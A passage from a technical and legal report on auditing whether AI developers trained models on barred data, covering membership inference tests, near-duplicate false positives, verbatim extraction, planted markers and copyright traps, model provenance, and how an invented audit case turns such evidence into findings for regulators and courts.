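The experiment covers one model with a billion parameters and one stage of its training. Larger models may remember more of a single document, and other training schedules may change how quickly a model forgets. Each inserted document also began at the start of a training window, which may have made it easier to detect. The researchers chose the plain reference score in advance but added several analyses later, including the standardised score, the separate thresholds and the tests on groups of documents. They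 did not try methods that use gradients or a model's internal activity.

### How many accusations would be right

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if the developer used few of the documents tested. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 1,000. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 unused documents. At a 3.8% true-positive rate, it correctly flags 38 of the 1,000 used ones, so only about 30% of the 128 accusations are right.

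In general, if p is the share of tested documents that the developer used,

share of accusations that are right = p × true-positive rate / [p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate].

The table applies this to the same 10,000 documents, using the rates from the twin experiment with Ai2's same-seed model as the reference.

| Test | False-positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share right |
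|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 1% | 38 | 90 | 30% |
| Plain score | 0.1% | 2 | 9 | 17% |
| Standardised score | 1% | 88 | 90 | 49% |
| Standardised score | 0.1% | 29 | 9 | 77% |
| Standardised score, threshold per domain | 1% | 314 | 90 | 78% |

A stricter threshold makes the plain score less trustworthy because it excludes a larger share of the used documents than of the unused ones. It makes the standardised score more trustworthy, but that score then misses 97% of the used documents.

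When the dispute is about one document, p is the probability before the test that the developer used it. If a download log already puts p at 50%, a flag from the plain score at a 1% false-positive rate raises the probability to 79%. If the auditor picked the document from a large pool of which the developer used 0.2%, the same flag raises the probability to less than 1%. The test is therefore more useful for strengthening an existing case than for finding suspect documents. These figures assume that the false-positive rate is 1%, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish that rate in a real dispute.

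The problem extends beyond language models. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (March 2026), Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer examined 13 published methods for testing whether a record was used to train a classifier. They called a result reliable if at least 95% of the records flagged as training records would be flagged correctly when one in ten of those tested was a training record. Only 16 of 61 combinations of method and dataset met this standard, though some of the others lacked the figures needed to judge them. One early method's flags were correct 97% of the time when half the records were training records, but 78% when one in ten was.

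No method in the review was at once reliable, light on computing and successful against a competitive model that had not *overfitted*. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Jebreel and colleagues counted heavy computing against a method because they were asking whether these methods threaten people's privacy. The amount of computing matters less to a regulator who can make the developer help.

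### Better tests for images and classifiers

Some recent methods do better at very low false-positive rates. Many build on LiRA, which trains reference models, some with the record and some without. LiRA fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the right answer and calculates which curve better matches the audited model's confidence.

Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, added a further comparison in September 2026. Their method, PL-MIA, compares the record's LiRA score with the scores of many records that the developer did not use. It turns each difference into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the developer had not used the record, and then combines the p-values:

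score = average of tan[(0.5 − p) × π].

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the score, 0.1 adds about 3 and 0.01 adds about 32, so a few very strong comparisons can outweigh many weak ones. Niu and colleagues set the threshold above the score of every unused image in their test and measured the share of used images each method detected. On three standard image collections, PL-MIA detected 3.4%, 13.2% and 5.5%, compared with 2.8%, 10.4% and 4.3% for the best competing method.

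These are relative gains of 23–28%, but the method still missed most of the used images. It also relied on 254 reference models. With only four, it identified almost none of the used images in the collection where it had done best, while a rival method called RMIA identified about 2%. The audited classifier for that collection was right on 99.9% of its training images and 67.1% of new ones, a gap far larger than the ten points that Jebreel and colleagues allow. The gains are real, but they don't resolve the review's main criticism. Niu and colleagues also did not test language models.

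Fine-tuned image generators are the most promising case. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, tested a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. They measured how well it restored a picture and subtracted the result for the original model. At a 1% false-positive rate, this method identified 91–99.8% of the pictures used in fine-tuning, depending on the dataset and the number of queries.

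When a product is built on a public model, an auditor can often download the original and use it as a reference. But this doesn't work for pictures that the original was also trained on. For those, Joseph and Hoshen compare the model's errors at neighbouring noise levels, which requires no second model. On three small generators trained from scratch, their method identified 62%, 12% and 10% of the training pictures.

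### Near-duplicates

An auditor can correctly detect that a model learned from a text but accuse the developer of using the wrong copy. This can happen because news agencies sell the same story to many papers, and websites copy one another. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) measures how often this leads to false accusations.

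They chose 200 news articles that had near-copies in a large news collection and 100 that did not. They fine-tuned 128 copies of the language model Pythia-2.8B, including or leaving out each article at random. They calibrated the LiRA test in the usual way, on models that had seen neither the article nor its near-copies, to a false-positive rate of 1%. The test wrongly flagged as used 99.7% of the left-out articles whose near-copies were in the training data. For articles without near-copies, the false-positive rate stayed close to 1%.

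The overall false-positive rate therefore depends on how common near-copies are. If one unused article in five has a near-copy in the training data, the rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 99.7%, or about 21%, although the auditor believes it is 1%.

Removing the closest duplicates and retraining did not solve the problem, because the looser copies that remained still caused false accusations in 92–99% of cases, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original caused them in only 10%, so most of the confusion came from shared wording. Liu and colleagues also tried raising the threshold, but when they raised it enough to cut the worst false-positive rate from 88% to 5%, the test went from catching 34% of the used articles without near-copies to catching none.

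The test still detects whether a model was trained on some version of an article, with an AUC of 0.98. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report this finding and give no verdict on the exact article unless they can rule out near-copies. If a publisher barred its own edition of a story but the developer had licensed an agency's version, the auditor would have to check training files or logs to find out which one was used. The models in this study were fine-tuned, and near-copies may have a weaker effect when they appear once among trillions of training tokens.

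These limits matter more as litigants begin to rely on the tests. Ertan, Böge and colleagues examine them in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (January 2026).

### Verbatim extraction

The strongest evidence that a model trained on a particular document is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. In the standard test, the auditor gives the model 50 tokens from the document and checks whether its continuation matches the original exactly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran this test on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 later ones. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so short matches are weak evidence. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among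 the later passages turned out to be text that the model had trained on.

An auditor should always run this kind of control, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also advises. A long match can be convincing even when the developer keeps its training data secret. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that memorisation is the overwhelmingly plausible explanation if the output is long enough and close enough to the original.

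With log-probabilities, an auditor can find memorised text that the model would almost never print. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, would produce each 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* when given the 50 tokens before it. They did the same for a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than any passage of the later book's own prose. Yet only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

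Failing to extract a document doesn't show that the developer left it out. Llama's training data also included the novel *Killer Instinct*, but the same method found almost no sign of it. Even a successful extraction doesn't establish which copy the developer used. If the model reproduces a misprint that appears only in the barred edition, that would help identify the copy.

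## Testing whether a whole collection was used, and planting markers in advance

Owners usually complain about a whole archive, which gives an auditor much more to measure than a single article. A *collection test* is a statistical test of whether a developer trained a model on a set of documents. It can succeed where tests of single documents fail, but it needs something valid to compare the documents with, and most of the disagreement about these tests is about that comparison.

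### Why weak signals add up

If training on a text raises its score by only a tenth of the standard deviation between texts, a used text outscores an unused one about 53% of the time. A collection test instead compares the average score of n used texts with that of n unused ones. The random error in that difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, so it shrinks as the groups grow.

| Texts in each group | Random error | Effect divided by error | p-value |
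|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 0.013 |
| 4,000 | 0.022 | 4.5 | 0.000004 |

A false signal caused by a mismatch between the two groups becomes more convincing in the same way. This is why Banaei and colleagues could detect use from 13 well-matched pairs but got false alarms when they compared unused papers with forum posts.

### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, described a collection test that many later designs build on. An author supplies a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a comparable set that the developer cannot have seen, such as rejected drafts. A neutral party who can obtain the model's log-probabilities then runs the test:

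1. **Split the texts.** She divides each set into two parts, A and B.
2. **Score them.** She computes 52 scores for each text. These include Min-K%, the zlib ratio, comparisons with reference models, and the change in the model's predictions when she adds typos or swaps in synonyms.
3. **Weight the scores.** Using only the A parts, a linear regression learns which combination of scores best separates suspect texts from unused ones.
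4. **Run one test.** She applies those weights to the B parts, which gives one number per text. A t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, then shows whether the suspect texts look more like training data.

The regression is needed because no single score worked everywhere. The synonym score, for example, did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts. With 52 scores, some will separate the A parts by chance, so the final test has to use texts that the regression has not seen.

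The researchers tested Pythia language models on all 20 parts of the Pile, the public text collection the models trained on. The Pile includes texts set aside from training. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part and often around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Comparisons between two groups of unused texts produced no false alarms.

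Twenty comparisons are too few to establish a low error rate, however. A test with a 10% false-positive rate would produce no false alarms in twenty independent comparisons about 12% of the time. Some other methods of handling outliers did produce false alarms, so the auditor should also choose a method in advance.

The Pile also provides a better comparison than most disputes can, because its used and unused texts come from the same distribution and so differ only by chance. When Maini and colleagues compared two sets of Wikipedia pages without this match, one of them written after 2023, Min-K% separated the sets with an AUC of about 0.7, even though Pythia had trained on neither.

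Later designs need less access to the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a test that doesn't use log-probabilities, but it fails if the developer used fewer than half of the suspect samples. The paper argues that dataset inference is no longer the right tool in such cases, although an order worded like Everalbum's would still cover those cases. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the collection and measuring how much its answers change on the rest. The answers change more if the model was already trained on the collection. This only works if the auditor can fine-tune the model.

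### The case against membership tests as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that neither kind of test can prove use, because nobody can establish its false-positive rate. For a document or collection x,

false-positive rate = probability that the test flags x, over all the models that training without x could have produced.

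Measuring this directly requires training such models, which outside auditors of a commercial product can rarely do. Instead, they use the one model they have and count how often the test flags other documents that were not in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a model trained without x has a loss on x of 0 in half of training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unused document is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag x in half of those runs, but an auditor who checks the test on the other documents will see no false alarms.

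They also object to each of the usual comparison sets. Documents written after the model's training ended differ in topic and style from earlier ones. Documents written just before and just after training ended are more alike, but the developer may have last copied the website a year earlier. The test would then cover only documents the developer never had and miss the older ones it used.

A less obvious problem with unpublished drafts is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites about them. The model will still assign a higher probability to the Potter text than to the same text about Osborne, so comparing the two will wrongly suggest that the developer used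 the books. A fair comparison would require replacing Potter with Osborne across the whole web and training another model.

This argument shows that the error rate is unknown, not that it is high. If the suspect set is a company's repair manuals, which nobody quotes or reviews, publication probably has little effect on other training data. A large difference between the manuals and their drafts would then be reasonable evidence of use. With news stories or bestsellers, the effect could be very large, as the near-duplicate experiments on single articles suggest. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that a company could discredit an auditor in court by showing how often her test flags examples that resemble the training data but were not used. An auditor can still present a collection test as supporting evidence, but should not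 present its p-value as the chance of a false accusation.

The objection about publication applies only weakly to the Pile experiments, because all the texts were already in circulation, so reviews and quotations could exist for the used and unused ones alike. A regulator could ask a developer for similar texts from the suspect source that the developer had set aside. But a developer that has such texts must have collected the source, and establishing that would settle much of the dispute without a test.

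### Synthetic comparison sets

Another response is to generate the comparison data, as *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) does for text. The original t-test gave p-values below 0.001 for both a used and an unused collection, so it would have produced a false positive against an innocent developer. Calibrating for the difference between real and synthetic writing kept the p-value below 0.001 for the used collection and raised it to 1.0 for the unused one. Synthetic data removes the need for drafts but not the effect of publication, because reviews quote the real chapter and never the synthetic one.

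*Dataset usage inference* estimates what fraction of a collection the developer used. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method for image generators. The method creates a synthetic variation of each suspect image to serve as an unused example. It also passes the suspect images through part of the same image software, so that both sets carry similar digital traces. It then computes membership scores for both sets and treats the suspect set as a mixture of used and unused images.

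For example, suppose 30% of unused images have very low scores, no used images do, and 12% of the suspect images do. Unused images must then make up 12/30, or 40%, of the suspect set, so the developer used the other 60%. If some used images also had very low scores, the developer would have used more than 60%.

The researchers tested four methods of estimating the fraction on sets of 1,000 images. The table shows the range of the methods' average errors in percentage points.

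| Audited model | Comparison with real unused images | Comparison with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| RAR-XL | 4.5–11.0 | 8.1–10.8 |
| RAR-XXL | 4.1–8.6 | 5.8–8.3 |
| VAR-24 | 8.0–17.4 | 11.2–12.6 |
| VAR-30 | 3.6–9.7 | 9.7–10.1 |
| DiT-RF-XL | 6.5–9.5 | 21.9–27.9 |

The first four models build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. For these, an error of about ten points is small enough to tell a quarter of a collection from three-quarters. If the tested fractions were evenly spread, always answering "50%" would give an average error of about 25 points, so the method was hardly better than that on DiT-RF-XL, a diffusion model like Stable Diffusion.

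In Łapacz and colleagues' own results, the step that gives both sets similar traces reduced the average error in only 4 of 20 combinations of model and estimator, although they credit it with much of the method's accuracy. The method's clearest advantage is speed. It took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor for RAR-XXL, whereas an earlier approach would have needed more than 1,500 hours to train even one comparison model.

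This does not answer Zhang and colleagues' objection. The researchers left out the case in which the developer used none of the images, so their results include no false-positive rate. The synthetic images are also not a random alternative to the published ones. The estimate is more useful once other evidence shows the developer used part of the collection, for example when a regulator is deciding on a proportionate remedy.

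### Drawing a marker at random

An owner can avoid the problem by creating the comparison before releasing the data. A *planted marker*, or canary, is a random string or altered text that the owner adds to the data so she can later detect whether a model was trained on it.

Suppose a publisher lists 1,000 equally likely nine-digit numbers, draws one at random and hides it in the code of a web page. She keeps the other 999 secret. Later, an auditor gets a model's log-probability for each number and ranks them. If the model has never trained on the page, the draw had no connection with the ranking, so the published number is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places. If it comes first, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. In general, for a marker ranked k or better among N candidates,

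false-positive rate ≤ k/N.

The model may naturally assign a higher probability to some numbers, such as 123-456-789, but the draw was equally likely to pick any number. The test doesn't require knowing the rest of the training data or training another model.

The draw must be random, and the publisher should keep a record of it that she can't change later. The marker must also be meaningless, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere. If a pirate site copies the whole page, it copies the marker too. A positive result therefore shows that the model trained on some copy of the marked page, but not where the developer got that copy. A publisher could narrow this down by giving each licensee a different marker.

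Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks and verbatim extraction as proof. A *watermark* uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text. They cite work that detected watermarked training data when as little as 5% of the training text was marked. For verbatim extraction, they estimate that the false-positive rate is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This ratio is tiny for a long and unusual passage.

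### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to include fictitious streets to catch competitors who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried the same idea with nonsense passages in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They inserted the passages into thousands of public-domain books, which then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table shows the AUC for telling these traps from similar passages the model never saw, using another language model as a reference.

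| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Traps were reasonably detectable only if they were long and repeated very many times. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the study contained. That much added text would be unacceptable in a printed novel, but an online publisher could spread hidden copies over many pages. In the study, a standard web crawler collected a trap that readers of the page could not see.

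For the longest traps with the most copies, the AUC also depended on wording, rising from about 0.65 for predictable text to about 0.8 for very surprising text. Without traps, two existing tests for whole books scored only 0.513 and 0.524 on this model. An AUC of 0.748 for one trap still leaves many errors, so an owner should plant several different traps and combine the results.

Developers usually clean their data before training, which may unintentionally remove markers. A negative result may therefore mean that the developer used the text after cleaning had removed the marker. Deleting duplicate documents leaves the traps inside each remaining document. Deleting repeated passages would remove most copies of a trap, though Meeus and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation for very large datasets. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) explores traps whose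 copies differ slightly, so that they are not exact duplicates.

### Invisible characters in fine-tuning data

Markers need far fewer copies in fine-tuning, because the dataset is smaller. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, mark documents with invisible Unicode characters. Each mark consists of a cue and a reply, which the owner inserts repeatedly into alternating sections of a document. An auditor can then test a model without log-probabilities by submitting a passage that contains the cue and checking whether the answer contains the reply.

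The statistics work as in the example with 1,000 numbers. A trusted organisation gives the owner K possible marks, and the owner picks one at random and leaves the rest unused. The auditor tries all K marks and ranks them by how often each one's reply appears.

In experiments on two open models with 7 billion parameters, the method detected 96.7% of marked collections with no false positives. With 40 marked documents, 4% of the fine-tuning set, the model reproduced the reply at a rate of more than 28% per document. A much lower rate would be enough if the auditor prompted the model repeatedly. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of producing the reply, 100 prompts would all fail 0.6% of the time.

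The marks survived six standard data-cleaning procedures and publication on four websites. Li and colleagues did not design them to withstand deliberate removal, so if a developer had a reason to look for marks, finding none is weak evidence that the収collection was not used. The results also come from fine-tuning, and a few dozen marked documents would probably have much less effect among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

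### Random strings that are already in the data

An owner has to plant a marker before anyone takes the data, so markers cannot help the OkCupid users whose photos were transferred in 2014. But some text collections already contain random strings that can serve the same purpose. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses file hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. The format of these strings is public, so an auditor can generate any number of equally likely alternatives and rank the real string among them. Such strings are common in computer code and technical forums. The paper reports finding 293 in a sample of about 0.2% of the Pile.

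In tests on Pythia and OLMo models, the method correctly identified which collections the models had trained on and gave no false positives. It also provides the random comparison that drafts and synthetic text lack.

However, the objection about publication can still apply, because people have reasons to copy these strings. The hash of a popular program may appear on hundreds of download pages, and a model could learn it from any of them. The auditor should use strings that appear only in the suspect collection, and search the web to check. A novel or a set of portraits may contain no such strings.

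### Tracing a model's descent from its training order

A model that a company has deleted may survive in fine-tuned copies whose records don't name it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, published a test for such descent in October 2025. It relies on the random order in which developers usually shuffle their training data. Language models remember texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. The test has three steps:

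1. Take a random sample of the original model's training texts and note each one's place in the training order.
2. Compute the suspect model's log-probability for each text, preferably subtracting that of an unrelated reference model.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these values and the training order.

If the suspect model was trained independently, any correlation with the original model's shuffle is due to chance, so the auditor can calculate an exact p-value without a comparison set. The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so she needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error with 10,000 texts, but ten standard errors with a million.

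The researchers tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, using about 100,000 tokens of text for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test gave its weakest results for three small models whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. It also revealed an apparent mistake in Pythia's documentation. One model listed as trained on the Pile without duplicates had almost certainly been trained on the version with them (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

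An auditor can estimate the log-probabilities from a model's answers if the service doesn't provide them. The test is much harder if she has only text that someone else generated with the model. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text. Another needs only a few hundred, but it requires retraining the last part of the original model several times on reshuffled data, and it has been tested mainly on very small models.

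A positive result shows that the suspected copy descends from the original model, so the auditor still has to establish that the original trained on tainted data. She also needs the original training order, which few companies publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles. A regulator that requires a company to destroy a language model could therefore have the company delete all the barred data but keep a record of the order of the lawful texts. If the company destroys that record too, nobody can use this test on a suspected copy.

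## Combining the evidence into an audit finding

One result rarely settles an audit. An auditor may have a training log for one model, a statistical test for another and only a suspicious bill for a third, and she has to turn this evidence into statements that a regulator or judge can use.

### An invented case

Suppose a company sells software to appliance repair shops. A manufacturer wrote 42,000 unpublished repair notes and gave the company 40,000 of them for a search tool, under a contract that barred using them for training. It held back the other 2,000, chosen at random, to check the search tool later. The manufacturer now suspects that the company trained language models on the notes. The company has three models and incomplete logs.

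| Model | Purpose | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk model | Advises technicians | A training log that lists the notes |
| Chat model | Talks to customers | A cloud bill for three weeks of computing, but no log |
| Ticket sorter | Sends each request to the right technician | A log that lists 600,000 labelled tickets of unknown origin |

The auditor starts with the cheapest and most direct evidence:

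1. **Secure the records.** She copies the logs, checkpoints and training files. She also writes down which behaviours she will measure, which statistical test she will run and what threshold she will use.
2. **Follow the lineage.** The digest in the help-desk model's log matches the notes. That model's usage log also shows 600,000 requests from an internal account in the week before the company trained the ticket sorter. An engineer confirms that the help-desk model wrote the sorter's labels.
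3. **Search the files.** She finds 38,100 of the notes in the help-desk model's training files and none in the ticket sorter's. The chat model's files are gone.
4. **Test the model without a log.** She compares the chat model's log-probabilities for 2,000 of the delivered notes with those for the 2,000 that the manufacturer held back. The p-value is 0.01, below her threshold of 0.05.
5. **Retrain where possible.** She trains the help-desk model five times with the notes and five times without them.
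6. **Check the repair.** The company has used an unlearning method on the help-desk model and says that the notes' effect is gone. She compares the repaired model with the five models that never had the notes.

She leaves out feature attribution, because no input field represents the notes.

In step 5, the models trained with the notes correctly answer 81.0% of test questions about repairs on average, 7.0 points more than the 74.0% for those trained without them. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the standard error of the gap is 0.8 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.51. With five models in each group, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 5.8 to 8.2 points. On ordinary customer letters, the gap is 0.2 points with a margin of 1.2, so she can't distinguish it from zero.

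The ticket sorter needs a different comparison. The auditor relabels the tickets with one of the models trained without the notes, then retrains the sorter on the new labels. Over repeated runs, the sorter's accuracy changes by 0.1 points, with a margin of 0.5.

The repaired help-desk model scores 74.2% on repair questions, which matches the models trained without the notes. But after fine-tuning on half of the notes, it reaches a chosen loss on the other half in 15 steps, while those models take 110 to 140. The repaired model has kept much of what it learned from the notes, although the accuracy test alone suggested otherwise.

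### What one positive test is worth

To work out the probability that the company used the notes, the auditor needs the p-value, the test's power, and an estimate of how likely use was before the test. The p-value of 0.01 does not by itself mean there is a 99% chance that the company used them. In trials on similar models that she trained herself, the test detected use 80% of the time. She puts the starting probability at 50% because of the unexplained computing bill and conflicting accounts from engineers.

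In 200 such cases, 100 with use of the tainted data and 100 without, a test with 80% power at the 5% significance level would flag 80 of the first group and 5 of the second. The probability of use after a positive result is therefore 80/85, or 94%. The other 20 cases with use and 95 without would test negative, so the probability of use after a negative result is 20/115, or 17%.

A shorter way to do this is with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of use by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate:

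| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 1% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 65% |

In most US civil cases, a claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. The same positive test meets that standard if the starting probability is 10%, but not if it is 5%. The auditor should therefore report the factor of 16 and let the court choose its own starting probability. She should also not count the computing bill again as separate support, because it is already part of her 50%.

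The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is 5%. Here the manufacturer drew the held-back notes at random and nobody published either set, which avoids most of the objections to collection tests. If the comparison set were rejected drafts or newer notes, she could not vouch for the 5%, or for the 94% calculated from it.

### Tests that share their errors

If a second test with the same power and threshold is also positive, the auditor can multiply the odds by 16 again, to get 256 to 1 (99.6%), only if the two tests' errors are independent. Errors are usually correlated when both scores are computed from the same log-probabilities. For example, if the delivered notes happen to contain more stock phrases than the held-back ones, both the zlib ratio and Min-K% may give false positives.

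Of the 200 cases, the first test flagged 80 with use and 5 without. If the second test also flags 76 of those 80 and 4 of those 5, the odds are 76 to 4, and the probability of use rises only from about 94% to 95%. To get these figures, the auditor has to run both tests on the same set of models, whose training data she knows. Without such trials, she should treat the two results as one piece of evidence.

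A recovered download log would add more, since a chance difference in wording can't produce a false log entry. An engineer's statement based on the same log would add little.

Running many tests and reporting only the best one weakens the evidence even more. If the model did not use the data, ten independent tests at the 5% level still have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one false positive. Even if at least one of the ten always detects real use, a positive result then multiplies the odds by only 2.5, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 71% instead of 94%. Trying several reference models or subsets of the notes and keeping the most striking result has the same effect.

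The simplest remedy is to name one test in advance, as the auditor did. She can also divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of ten tests must reach 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even when the tests are related, but makes each test more likely to miss real use of tainted data. Testing many models also produces false positives. An auditor who tests twenty untainted models at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average.

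Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose similar standards for court. They would admit membership tests only as supporting evidence, because of the tests' known error rates. They would also require the expert to register a reproducible protocol beforehand and check the results against training records.

### Wording the finding

The auditor answers the four questions separately and names the model, the behaviour and the evidence each time:

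1. **Use.** "The company trained the help-desk model on at least 38,100 of the notes, according to its log and training files. It probably trained the chat model on the notes or on text copied from them. One test, which we chose in advance, multiplies the odds of this by 16. We found no notes in the ticket sorter's training files, but the help-desk model wrote its labels."
2. **Affected outputs.** "The notes raised the help-desk model's accuracy on repair questions by 5.8 to 8.2 points. We found no effect on customer letters, and could have missed one of about a point. We found no effect on the ticket sorter's accuracy. We could not measure the effect on the chat model, because the company has no record of how it trained that model."
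3. **Components.** "The help-desk service runs a model trained on the notes, the ticket service runs a model derived from it, and the chat service probably runs a model trained on them. We did not locate the effect within any model."
4. **Removal.** "The repaired help-desk model performs like one that never had the notes, but relearns them about eight times as fast. The company has not removed their effect."

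The phrase "or on text copied from them" is needed because the search tool lawfully quoted the notes to technicians, and the company may have trained the chat model on saved conversations containing those quotations. The collection test can't distinguish this from training on the original files.

### Which tool supports which statement

The table assumes that the auditor has used each tool correctly.

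| Tool | Access needed | Question | A positive result supports | A negative result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage records | Training logs | Use; affected products | The run used the data or a model built from it | Little, unless the logs are complete |
| Monitoring logs | Records of the running service | Removal; gaps in lineage | Outputs changed, or a "deleted" model was still running | Nothing about training data |
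| Feature attribution | Model queries, sometimes weights | Affected outputs, if the barred item is an input field | The model relies on that field | Nothing about training data |
| Search of training data | Training files | Use | The developer had this material in its files | No match in the files searched |
| Influence estimates | Weights and suspect data | Affected outputs | This data deserves a retraining test | Little, especially if there are duplicates |
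| Component analysis | Weights | Components | Changing this part changes the behaviour | Little, because the effect may be spread out |
| Single-document test | Log-probabilities | Use | Weak evidence of training on some version of the document | Very little |
| Collection test | Usually log-probabilities, plus a valid comparison set | Use | Training on the collection or close copies | Some evidence against use, if the power is known |
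| Planted marker | Outputs or log-probabilities | Use | Training on some copy of the marked data | Little, because cleaning may remove markers |
| Verbatim extraction | Outputs | Use; affected outputs | The model memorised some copy of the passage | Little |
| Retraining without the data | Training files, code and computing budget | Affected outputs; removal | An effect of a stated size | No effect larger than the margin of error |
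| Relearning check | Weights and suspect data | Removal | The model retains part of what it learned | Weak evidence of removal |

### How much dependence a legal claim needs

The legal consequences of these findings depend on the standard that applies. If a regulator's order covers models developed "in whole or in part" from the notes, the training log is enough to show that it covers the help-desk model, and the seven-point gain is irrelevant. The ticket sorter is a harder case because it doesn't measurably depend on the notes, but its labels come from a model trained on them. A regulator could therefore argue that the company developed the sorter partly from the notes.

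A claim for money may require measuring how much the tainted data affected the system. Suppose the manufacturer also sues for copyright infringement. According to Mukherjee and Chang, US law lets an owner recover actual damages and the profits attributable to the infringement, and the infringer has to separate those profits from the rest. The company would therefore want the auditor's retraining results, and its missing records for the chat model would count against it. But the results don't convert directly into money. A seven-point gain in accuracy might account for most of the product's sales if rival products score 75%, or for almost none if customers buy it for its price.

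Trade secret law offers another measure. A court can bar a company from using a product for as long as lawful development would have taken, and Mukherjee and Chang suggest doing the same for tainted models. If writing equivalent notes would have taken nine months, the ban would last nine months. The ban addresses the company's head start, which data dependence does not measure. None of the tools in the table can estimate that head start, so the auditor would need evidence about hiring, licensing and costs.

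Whether a court should order deletion at all depends on whether deletion would be proportionate. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in that case and various others, and proposes questions courts and regulators should ask before ordering it. Another article on the subject, Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, was still awaiting publication when Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed it in *Scaling Laws* in August 2026.

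The main objection to a proportionality test is that it weakens deterrence. A company that expects to lose only the measured benefit of barred data risks little by using the data. The test also favours companies whose records are too poor to measure the effect, unless the court makes the company bear that uncertainty. For the ticket sorter, though, the case against deletion seems strong. Deleting it would deprive the company of a working product and take away almost nothing it gained from the notes.

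### Following taint into later models

Mukherjee and Chang would treat the ticket sorter more strictly. Their concern is "copyright laundering", in which a developer trains one model on protected works, trains a second on the first one's outputs, and so on until nobody can trace the original works. They borrow from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule in US criminal procedure, which keeps evidence out of court if the police obtained it through an illegal search. Their proposal has five steps:

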